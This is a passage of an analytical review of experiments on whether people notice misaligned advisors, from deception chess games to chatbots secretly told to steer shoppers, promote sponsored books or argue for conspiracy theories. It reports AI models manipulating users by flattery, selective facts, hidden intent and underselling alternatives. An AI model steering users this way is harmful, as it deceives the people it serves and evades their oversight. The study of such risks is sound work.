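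The result depends on the misaligned advisor having a known bias. A shopper who suspects an assistant of favouring the retailer's own brand will trust it less after it recommends that brand, even if the brand is the best buy, so an aligned assistant has a reason to recommend a rival's. It has this reason only if it, or the company behind it, gains from being believed later. The problem is also smaller if the advisor can prove what it knew or values telling the truth for its own sake. Concern for reputation does not always favour the safe answer. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) finds circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position to protect their reputations.

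### A chess experiment with two kinds of advisor

A chess saboteur wants the player to lose, but it doesn't consistently favour particular moves, because the moves that serve its purpose change from one position to the next. The proposal by Miller and colleagues was meant to show how players and advisors would handle this by letting programs work out their own strategies.

The design has four players: a user, an opponent, an aligned advisor and a misaligned one. All four are AI systems at first, and they would learn by playing enormous numbers of games, as AlphaZero did. At the start of each game the user gets one of the two advisors at random. The user knows how likely each advisor is but not which one it got. Before every move the advisor sends a message, which can be a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Both advisors have far more computing power than the user and so play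 much better.

The user and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any advantage from the advisor shows up in the results. The opponent trains separately and never learns that advisors exist. Miller and colleagues want it unaware because people would probably first ask a powerful AI about the natural world, such as how to cure a disease, and nature does not adapt when somebody gets help.

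To test whether the user follows advice, the experimenters have it choose a move before it hears any. Afterwards it may only keep that move or switch to one the advisor proposed. This records the user's own answer whenever the two disagree. The measure of reliance described earlier requires that answer, and most studies of ordinary advice don't record it.

The main result would be the probability of alignment below which the user ignores the advisor. If users ignored every advisor that was less than 40 percent likely to be aligned, Miller and colleagues would consider this a worse result than a cut-off of 20 percent, because users could get less help from advisors they had reason to distrust. The experimenters could then test how the cut-off changes when the skill gap widens, when messages get longer or when the user may ask questions. Once the programs had been trained, people could play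 the user.

### Moves that only look good

A misaligned chess advisor has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, once the opponent can exploit them. If it recommended the worst move, the player would notice and stop listening. Whether a move looks good depends on how people see chess, so besides being skilled at the game, the advisor has to predict which dangers a player of this strength will overlook. Miller and colleagues point to a modified AlphaZero that had some success in predicting when human players would make a serious mistake.

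The bad move is also difficult to time. If the opponent fails to punish it, the player may discover what was wrong with it while there is still time to recover, and the advisor then loses its influence for the rest of the game. If the advisor gives too many good moves first, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without further help. An advisor in Sobel's situation can wait for a bigger decision, but a chess game may end before one comes.

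Chris Land, a chess master who has coached students, describes a simpler method. Players often miss the best move because it never occurs to them. Land shows students a position, offers them three moves and asks which is best. They compare the three carefully and explain their choice, but miss a fourth that gives immediate checkmate. A deceptive advisor can likewise recommend a weak move by comparing it with weaker ones, and every comparison may be accurate.

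The aligned advisor has the opposite problem, because its best moves can look like mistakes. In chess endings with few pieces, where computers have calculated the best move in every position, the right move sometimes looks wrong even to strong players. The user can't easily tell such a move from sabotage, and the misaligned advisor can repeat any reassurance the aligned one gives. The aligned advisor may therefore have to recommend moves the user can recognize as strong and withhold stronger ones that look wrong. As in Morris's model, the user then loses some of the advisor's knowledge because an honest report would look suspicious. The loss is largest where the advisor sees something the user does not, which is the main reason to have a stronger player as an advisor.

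### The Deception Chess games

In October 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a related experiment that needed only human advisors. A chess player would get advice from three experts, two of them lying, to see whether the player would still improve. Yudkowsky meant it as a small model of people who ask untrustworthy AI systems how to make AI safe. Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, turned the idea into a plan on 25 October and recruited volunteers.

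In Zane's plan, the opponent would reliably beat the player, and the advisors would reliably beat the opponent. The advisors could argue with each other but could not use chess engines, since they were supposed to explain their own reasoning. They also could not settle disputes by playing test games, because nobody can try out a plan for AI in a separate world before using it in ours. In practice, the volunteers' ratings were too close together to find an opponent who was reliably stronger than the player and reliably weaker than the advisors.

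| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisors (one honest, two deceptive) | Roughly 1500–1600 on the same scale | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 on the US scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com but probably weaker |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | About 2½ hours | A little over 2 hours |
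| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's judgment of the advisors | 70% confident that a deceiver was honest | Identified both deceivers |

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports on the first game, in which Zane was the honest advisor. The deceivers, under the names Aphyer and AdamYedidia, began by recommending good opening moves. On move 7 Adam recommended a bishop move that the group rejected as too risky, and he later suspected that it had given him away. A chess engine rated it about as good as the move Alex played. Adam did real damage on move 17 by recommending a pawn advance, which met little objection. Zane had considered two of the opponent's possible replies but missed the one that made the advance a mistake.

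On move 21 Alex had to choose between an active queen move and a cautious one. Zane recommended the active move. Aphyer privately thought it was clearly best too, so he made up the objection that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting this. Alex believed him and played the cautious move. The engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped. Aphyer had tried to mislead Alex, but he saved him from a possibly decisive blunder and gained his trust. A record of results could not have exposed Aphyer's intent, because his advice was correct.

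Zane, an honest advisor, also looked deceptive on move 30 after recommending a pawn advance that gave up material to reach a simpler, winning position. The others were suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex played something else, though he was so far ahead that it made no difference. Zane later wondered whether an honest advisor should avoid recommending such moves, but noted that it is risky to serve someone's interests by being less than honest with them. One reader suggested that the advisor openly say the best move looks suspicious and offer a safer one alongside it. The player could then make the trade-off, but a deceiver could say the same thing to make the safer-looking move more tempting.

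Alex won comfortably but did not detect who was misleading him. Adam had admitted near the end that he was lying. That left Zane and Aphyer, and Alex thought there was a 70 percent chance that Aphyer was the honest one.

Max lost the second game. He was unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisors meant. On move 22 Blake Young, one of the deceivers, urged him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor Bekaert, the honest advisor, insisted this was a terrible blunder. Max was worried about the clock and took the rook at once. The opponent took his queen on the next move and checkmated him eleven moves later. Afterwards Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when he heard there were two, he correctly named Henri Lemoine as the other, with 90 percent confidence.

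It is unclear whether Max already distrusted Blake when he took the rook, or only after he saw the harm it did him. If he already distrusted Blake, the game shows that detecting deception helps little when someone lacks the time or skill to act on it. The honest advisor, Conor, was also at a greater disadvantage than in the first game. Max could follow only a move or two ahead, so the advisors had to argue from general principles, which Conor found harder than the deceivers did.

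### Judging a move and finding one

Alex concentrated on whether each recommended move would leave him better off than the alternatives, rather than on working out who was lying. He found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself, and the advisors often suggested moves that he recognized as good but would not have considered. He noted that OpenAI's plan for AI safety assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and said the game gave no reason to reject that assumption. But he doubted that his success would carry over to a much larger skill gap.

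Part of this is clearly right, because choosing among three suggestions is a smaller task than choosing among the thirty or more legal moves a chess position often has. Alex also knew that one advisor was honest. When all three recommended the same move, he knew the honest one had recommended it, and he treated such agreement as a strong signal. A user with a single advisor has no comparable check.

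But to judge a move, the player has to look for the opponent's strongest reply. Alex accepted the bad pawn advance on move 17 because neither he nor the honest expert beside him found the answer to it. A capable misaligned advisor will therefore choose recommendations whose flaws are hard to find. Recognizing a refutation that somebody else points out is far easier, which is the idea behind having a second advisor argue the other side.

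In an exercise for LessWrong readers, Willis (2023, *AI debate*) wrote the arguments of two imaginary chess AIs, one truthful and one deceptive, for each of two positions. A reader who estimated their rating at about 1450 on Chess.com questioned both AIs about the second position. The reader ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive AI and played its move, which turned an advantage worth about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The reader had set several traps for the AIs, but all of them concerned a different reply from the one that refuted the move. The reader said afterwards that they would never have found the refuting reply in a real game.

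In the first position, the same reader agreed with the truthful AI's recommendation but rejected it anyway. The supporting analysis was too long to check and left out a strong move that the reader had found. The reader took the omission for deception, but Willis had included only the moves that seemed more intuitive to keep the text short. The deceptive AI's arguments might have seemed just as doubtful if the reader hadn't been too tired by then to examine them as closely.

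Stronger players did no better. Two readers who gave their ratings as 1900 and 2100, on different scales, also preferred the weaker move in that position, though Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in strength for a fair test. A reader rated about 1400, who found both positions too complex to analyse, leaned towards the truthful AI each time because its rival had skipped over obvious replies. Another reader chose the right move in the first position because it looked unnatural, reasoning that Willis must have got it from a computer. That reasoning wouldn't help with a real AI advisor, because its good and bad recommendations all come from a computer.

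### How much two games can show

Alex's win is better evidence than it may seem, because he was expected to lose. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9 percent against it. But the opponent's rating was a guess, and Alex never played it without advice. Aphyer thought the opponent played far worse than expected, giving away pawns in the opening and collapsing after move 25. The second game is even weaker evidence, because the player who lost it was a beginner who struggled with the notation and would probably have lost with three honest advisors.

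The deceivers in the first game were also poor stand-ins for a superhuman AI. They were only about 700 points stronger than Alex, they misjudged positions, and they could not coordinate because they had not been told which of the others was honest. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later, as Sobel's model would suggest. But he overestimated the opponent and waited so long that the game ended before he had used that trust. He thought fifteen more moves would probably have been enough. An advisor that could predict the course of the game would not have made this mistake.

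The games provide almost no evidence about how well people detect deception. With Adam ruled out, Alex was choosing between two people, and someone who is 70 percent confident should be wrong three times in ten. Max had a one in three chance of naming both deceivers by guessing. The first game does show that a player can make good use of advice while being wrong about who is honest, as Carla did in the invented example at the start, but one case can't show how often this happens.

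A more informative version would have the same player face the same opponent many times, alone in some games and with an advisor in others, and record the player's own choice before each piece of advice, as Miller and colleagues proposed. No such experiment seems to have followed. *Chess*, LessWrong's index of posts about the game, lists Land's January 2024 proposal for a similar contest, but no further games. Zane later confirmed in a comment on *Deception Chess* that the project had stopped after two games. Another comment there suggested replacing all five participants with language models that could consult chess programs of different strengths, which would make hundreds of games practical. There appear to be no published results from such a version, or from one in which people take advice from engines trained to make them lose.

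## Whether people notice that a chatbot is steering them

The players in the Deception Chess games knew that somebody was lying to them, but people who ask a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy usually get no such warning. In three large experiments that roughly matched this second situation, participants talked to a chatbot without knowing its aim, then made a choice or stated a belief. They had no second advisor and no record of the chatbot's past advice.

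### Everyday decisions with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* gave 233 people three decisions each. Some participants chose what to buy (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop), and the others chose how to respond to emotional problems (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend, criticism at work). Each decision came with a description of a fictional user's needs and four options. For the purchases, one option met the user's needs and budget, one exceeded the budget, and one had a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. The fourth resembled an online scam, since buyers could only pre-order it and it had few or no reviews. For the emotional problems, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

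Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version was instructed to give unbiased help. The second had a secret scoring rule that awarded 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the best one. The third had the same rule and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three had the participant's results from a short personality test.

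| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Kept or moved to the best option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Called the advisor helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of steering | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
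| Kept or moved to the best option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |
| Called the advisor helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of steering | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Even with the neutral advisor, more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option, including moves from one harmful option to another. The hidden aim therefore accounts for about 33 of the 61 percentage points. Participants also rated the best purchase on a ten-point scale before and after the conversation. The average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2 with the neutral advisor, but fell from 6.4 to 5.8 with the advisor that had a hidden aim.

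These figures come from the preprint. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the published version, gives the effects in a different form. According to the commentary, the misaligned advisors raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The preprint and the commentary give the same shares of people who called each advisor helpful. The preprint's gap for emotional problems is closer to 30 points than 20, so the size of that effect seems to depend on how it is calculated.

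Adding the list of tactics did not make the advisor more effective. The researchers somewhat overstate this result when they conclude that a hidden objective is enough to steer people. Even without the list, the advisor had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personal vulnerabilities before each reply. It was planning how to influence each person, which a chatbot with only a conflict of interest would not necessarily do.

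Participants bought nothing and the budget belonged to a fictional user, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own money. But the budget and the product descriptions were on the screen throughout, which gave participants the facts they needed to reject the overpriced tracker. Someone taking advice from a much more knowledgeable advisor often doesn't have such facts.

### Can people call an advisor helpful and still suspect it?

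The researchers take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that participants were largely unaware of being manipulated, but they did not ask participants whether the advisor had a hidden motive. They asked an open-ended question about how helpful the advisor was and sorted the answers into "helpful" and "not helpful". They also asked what participants thought of the advisor overall and searched those answers for signs of suspicion.

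People can find an advisor helpful and still notice that it is steering them. In the study, 38 people discussed purchases with the advisor that had a list of tactics. Of these, 30 called it helpful and 11 mentioned signs of steering, so at least three did both. Similarly, a customer can find a salesperson's explanation of the differences between two cameras useful while knowing that the salesperson earns a commission.

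Five of the 39 people who discussed emotional problems with the neutral advisor did not find it helpful. Only one of the 39 mentioned signs of steering, so at least four people were dissatisfied with an aligned advisor without suspecting it of steering them.

A rating of "helpful" is therefore very weak evidence about the advisor's aim. Suppose a purchasing advisor is equally likely to be the neutral one or the one with a hidden aim and no list of tactics. If a user calls it helpful, the probability that it is neutral rises only from 50 to 53 percent, because nearly all users call both advisors helpful. Nonalgorithmic makes the same point about hospitals that survey clinicians about their satisfaction with an AI model.

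Suspicion was much more informative. Across both kinds of decision, 23 of the 154 people with a misaligned advisor mentioned signs of steering, compared with 1 of the 79 people with a neutral one. If the two kinds of advisor were equally common, someone who voiced a suspicion would be right about nine times in ten. That estimate is rough because it depends on a single false alarm. Nobody asked people directly whether they were suspicious, so the share who suspected a misaligned advisor was probably higher than the 15 percent who said so.

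### Books that the chatbot had a reason to promote

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people directly whether they noticed steering. They had 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. They did not tell most participants about the sponsorship.

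Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- a search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books
- the same persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them
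- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbot ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their main measure of detection is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed nothing score zero. This measure combines noticing bias or promotion with identifying the sponsored books, so the table also shows the two separately.

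| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Correct share of the books named by those who noticed | Combined detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

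Replacing a search page with a chatbot barely changed how often people chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them increased it greatly. Assuming nobody avoided a sponsored book because of the sales pitch, the persuasive chatbot led about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book to choose a sponsored one.

Only about 22 percent of people reported bias in the persuasive chatbot, and this overstates how many noticed the persuasion. About 11 percent also reported bias on the search page and with the neutral chatbot, where the only promotion was the order of the books. On the search page, those people named the right books hardly more often than chance, so most of them were probably guessing. This suggests that only about half of the 22 percent noticed bias because of the persuasion. The study had no version of the shop without any promotion,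 so it didn't measure how often people report bias when there is none.

People who noticed the persuasion usually named the right books. This fits the earlier experiment, in which few people became suspicious but most of those who did had good reason. Participants seem to have had trouble with realizing there was anything to look for, not with working out what it was.

### Hiding the intent and disclosing it

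Salvi and colleagues describe the chatbot that hid its intent as the most worrying version because it influenced people while remaining almost invisible, but it also influenced far fewer people than the openly persuasive one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly persuasive one raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share noticing bias by 12. The chatbot that hid its intent raised these shares by 14 and 4 points, so influence and noticing fell by similar proportions.

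The models seem to have hidden their intent mainly by persuading less. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words for the openly persuasive chatbot, and they tailored fewer of their recommendations to the reader's tastes. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for such differences in the text, the gap in influence between the two chatbots almost disappeared. There is therefore no sign here that the models found a way to persuade just as strongly while leaving fewer signs of it. A seller might still prefer the chatbot that hides its intent if customers who notice the promotion go elsewhere.

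The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The labels may have helped a little, but they did not solve the problem, since more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book.

Only 40 percent of these participants reported any bias, even though the researchers had told all of them about the promotion. Some may have ignored the warning. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot talked about the books. Others may have thought that openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias. In that case, the detection score understates what they knew, and they chose a sponsored book knowing it was being promoted. A label on a book is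 also a milder disclosure than being told that a bank profits from the investment it recommends.

### Did the steering leave readers worse off?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five versions of the shop. Participants' confidence that the book suited them was also about the same across versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those who felt pushed into a choice would have taken the money.

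Another explanation is that most participants cared little about the book, so they had little reason to examine the recommendation closely. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar. People may be more alert when they choose a pension or a medical treatment, but the advisor's advantage in knowledge would also be greater.

The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's request. A sponsored book was therefore on average as good a match as the others, and readers who followed the chatbot lost at most the difference between two fairly similar books. L in the break-even formula was close to zero. These advisors were misaligned, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether people notice advice that does them serious harm. A retailer that promoted its most overpriced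 products would be a better test.

The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and let participants reconsider. With the persuasive chatbot, the share who chose to keep their book rather than take the dollar fell from 37.6 to 32.4 percent, as 26 people switched to the dollar and five switched to the book. The share fell just as much among those who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that they had not learned everything they considered relevant from the labels. Among participants who used the search page, the share barely changed.

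### What people would have had to notice

The persuasive chatbots rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false. They praised sponsored books in superlatives and linked them to the reader's tastes, while describing the other books flatly or with a caveat. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot cast doubt on the alternatives or made them sound dull. This is only a correlation, because the wording was left to the models, and some readers may have prompted more of this treatment than others.

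If it is right, it helps explain why so few people noticed. Readers can easily see enthusiasm for one book, but they have to know what a fair description of the other four would look like to realize that the chatbot is underselling them. Land's chess students overlooked the best move for a similar reason.

### Do true arguments persuade better than false ones?

People who fail to notice a misaligned advisor could still be fairly safe if arguments for true claims were much more persuasive than arguments for false ones, a difference called the *truth advantage*. They would then accept more good advice than bad by following the more convincing argument, even if they never wondered about the advisor's aim.

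*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the studies they allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Participants rated the theory again after the discussion.

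The table shows how far beliefs moved. The last column applies the break-even formula, assuming the theory is false, so each point towards disbelief counts as a gain and each point towards belief as a loss. If the probability that the chatbot is arguing against the theory is higher than the value in this column, a conversation makes the average participant's belief more accurate.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Break-even probability |
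|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 53% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 53% |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. With GPT-4o, the two effects did not differ reliably, and with the other models, the direction of the difference varied. These participants were like the user in the earlier example who accepts good and bad advice equally often.

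The participants were easier to persuade because the researchers had selected people with no firm opinion. Someone who knows the evidence for the moon landings would presumably be harder to convince that they never happened. Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect stand-in for false claims. For example, one common topic was whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed.

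Participants in these studies also did not clearly rate the chatbot as more biased when it was misleading them. In the study with safeguards removed, they rated the chatbot arguing for the theory and the one arguing against it about equally biased, but thought the one arguing for it had stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was more cooperative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more after the one that promoted the theory. The results with standard GPT-4o were similar. In an analysis that pools all four studies, however, the chatbot arguing against the theory got better ratings, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer the one that misleads them.

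Checking individual facts would not have fully protected people, because most of what GPT-4o stated in favour of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 11 points with both the standard model and the one without safeguards. The model could mislead without lying by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

### Where the truth did have an advantage

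Arguments against a theory were more likely to produce large changes in belief. With safeguards removed, 16 percent of those who heard such arguments moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent of those who heard arguments in favour. Arguments in favour more often produced small changes, persuading many people that the theory might be true but fewer that it was.

A larger gap appeared when Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard arguments against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in its favour by about 9 points each and Gemini by 4, but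 none of these increases was statistically reliable.

Although nobody actually posted anything, people may have been more careful with a public statement than with a private rating, perhaps because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. This would suggest that they had doubts the rating did not capture. But many people would also hesitate to post about a conspiracy theory they believed, because it might make them look foolish. A false claim without that stigma, such as an exaggerated estimate of an investment's returns, might spread as easily as a true one.

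Costello and colleagues also told standard GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it was on. This made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but no less effective at arguing against them. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, it still raised belief, but only 64 percent as much as without the instruction.

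Instructing a chatbot to be accurate protects users only if the people who control it want it to be accurate. A company that wanted to mislead its customers would leave the instruction out. Even with the instruction, accurate but one-sided arguments persuaded participants, so the limit on what the model could say protected them more than their own ability to tell a good case from a bad one. It is a separate question whether people get better at telling the difference when they repeatedly find out how an advisor's recommendations turned out.

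### Correcting the belief afterwards

Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the chatbot might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the study with safeguards removed, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its original level. The correction also more than reversed the effect of standard GPT-4o. The damage was therefore easy to undo, at least within the same session.

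But participants didn't have to notice the steering themselves, because the researchers told them that the chatbot had probably misled them. The researchers also gave the correcting model the whole conversation and the first chatbot's secret instructions. Outside the study, someone misled by a financial chatbot gets neither the warning nor a correcting model with that information, so they have no particular reason to look for a correction.

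Participants might also have believed whichever chatbot they talked to last. Costello and colleagues partly tested this in the final study by also holding the second conversation with people who had first heard arguments against the theory. Those people kept their new disbelief. However, the correcting model's task was to rebut false claims, and it probably had fewer to rebut in these conversations.

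### Advisors that follow instructions to mislead

In all three experiments, the misaligned advisors got their aims from written instructions, so the researchers know what each advisor was trying to do and can tell whether a participant's suspicion was correct. This setup is also realistic for a shop that tells its chatbot what to sell, but it is less informative about how often chatbots mislead people without being told to.

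Whether GPT-5.2 follows such instructions depends on the task. When Costello and colleagues told it to argue for conspiracy theories, it complied in only 21 percent of conversations and mostly argued against them, and participants' belief in them fell by 14 points. Yet the same model was one of the five that promoted sponsored books, and Salvi and colleagues found no reliable difference between the models in how often they succeeded. A model that usually argues against conspiracy theories may still steer people toward a product for reasons it does not disclose.

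The instructions also required these advisors to steer the participant within a single session, so participants had a chance to notice it every time. A misaligned advisor could instead wait for an important decision, as in Sobel's model, which would give people far fewer chances to catch it.

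## Whether knowing about a conflict of interest protects people

Most people in the experiments above did not know that their chatbot had an aim of its own. An obvious remedy is to tell them, but the warning and labels in the bookshop experiment made little difference. The sponsored books were about as good as the others, though, so readers lost little by ignoring the warning and labels. Finance provides harder tests because some financial products are plainly worse than others, and human advisors have long earned commission for selling the worse ones.

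### Human advisors on commission

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisors. Some auditors presented a portfolio that suited the advisor's interests, such as one built by chasing funds with high recent returns. Others presented one that went against those interests, such as a set of very cheap index funds, which copy a stock market index. The advisors failed to correct the clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisors. They recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

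Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, hired people to visit life insurance agents in India and ask for a recommendation. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. A customer who bought term insurance and put the rest of the money in a savings account could get more than six times as much value as from a whole life policy. This makes the whole life policy a *dominated option*, one that leaves the user worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. Recommending it is harder to defend than recommending an expensive fund, whose managers may beat the index. Whole life policies also earn agents many times more commission.

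Insurance agents recommended products that were worse than an available alternative in 60 to 90 percent of visits, depending on the experiment. In a pilot of 60 visits by people who needed term insurance, only 9 percent got the right advice. Anagol and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2017.

Commissions explain only part of the agents' behavior. In one experiment, some visitors described a need for one kind of policy but said they preferred the other. Agents responded to the mistaken preference as much as to the need, even when the suitable policy would have paid them more. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer makes a sale less likely. A customer who knew exactly how the agent was paid, and expected every recommendation to follow the commission, would therefore have misjudged some recommendations.

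Neither audit measured whether ordinary clients notice bad advice, because the "clients" worked for the researchers. Some indirect evidence suggests that many don't. About 90 percent of Indian buyers got their insurance through an agent, and more than 80 percent of the policies sold in 2000 combined insurance with savings. Some of those buyers may have wanted such a policy before they met the agent. Agents also gave worse advice to visitors who seemed to know less about insurance, so clients who are less able to notice bad advice were more likely to get it.

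### How disclosure can backfire

In July 2010 the Indian regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on a type of policy linked to the stock market. Anagol and colleagues compared visits just before and just after the change. Agents became much less likely to recommend that policy, but the advice did not improve, because they instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. This result comes from the 2013 draft, and the abstract of the 2016 version no longer mentions it, so it deserves less weight than the main finding.

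Even a disclosure rule that covers every product can make things worse. Anagol and colleagues report that in a 2005 laboratory study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, disclosure made people trust their advisors more, and the advisors took advantage of this by giving worse advice. Admitting to a conflict of interest can make an advisor look honest. It may also make the advisor feel freer to exaggerate, since the user has been warned.

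A wary user can still lose, as this invented example shows. A buyer asks an agent what a house is worth, and the agent earns more if the buyer pays more. The house is worth $300,000. If the agent doesn't disclose this incentive, the agent says $320,000, and the buyer believes it and overpays by $20,000. If the agent does disclose it, the buyer subtracts $15,000 from whatever the agent says, but the agent now says $350,000, so the buyer overpays by $35,000. Disclosure helps only if it increases the buyer's discount by more than it increases the agent's exaggeration, and the buyer cannot see how much the agent is exaggerating.

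Telling customers about the product has sometimes worked better than disclosing the seller's commission. Anagol and colleagues cite a study by Bertrand and Morse in which borrowers took out fewer expensive payday loans after seeing how the fees would add up over time. But they also cite a study in which simple summaries of fund fees only slightly improved the choices of university staff and business students.

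### Two funds that track the same index

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested disclosure with a chatbot and a choice that has a right answer. In each of six periods, their 2,300 investors each received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up index. Fund A deducted 2 units from every payment and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B deducted 6 units and 3 percent.

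If the investor pays in x units per period, the fund pays out

(x − β)(1 − α) × M

where β is the fee on each payment, α is the final fee and M is a growth factor that depends only on the index. Since M is the same for both funds, an investor can compare them without predicting the market.

| Payment per period | Fund A, before growth | Fund B, before growth | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 38 × 0.91 = 34.58 | 34 × 0.97 = 32.98 | A |
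| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

M is about 16.6 if the index rises in all six periods and about 4.2 if it falls in all six. An investor who pays in 40 units therefore ends up with 573 units in A or 547 in B in the best case, and with 146 in A or 139 in B in the worst. The two funds are equal at a payment of 66.7 units, so B is the dominated option for smaller payments and A for larger ones.

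The investors had to settle their payment before they saw the fees. Those in one group then chose a fund alone. The others first talked with an advisor, who was randomly assigned a fund to promote.

The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had instructions to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards its assigned fund, answer in at most three short sentences and never mention that it was committed to a fund. When Greubel and colleagues simply asked the same model which fund was better, it was right 99 percent of the time. The chatbot's recommendations of the dominated fund were therefore mostly misleading advice rather than honest mistakes.

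One group used this chatbot with no information about its interests. A second group heard that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They did not learn the size of the bonus or which fund would earn it. The remaining groups talked with a human advisor, either an ordinary participant or someone who worked as a financial advisor, and knew that the advisor could earn such a bonus.

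| Share choosing the better fund | Advisor promotes the better fund | Advisor promotes the dominated fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no disclosure | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
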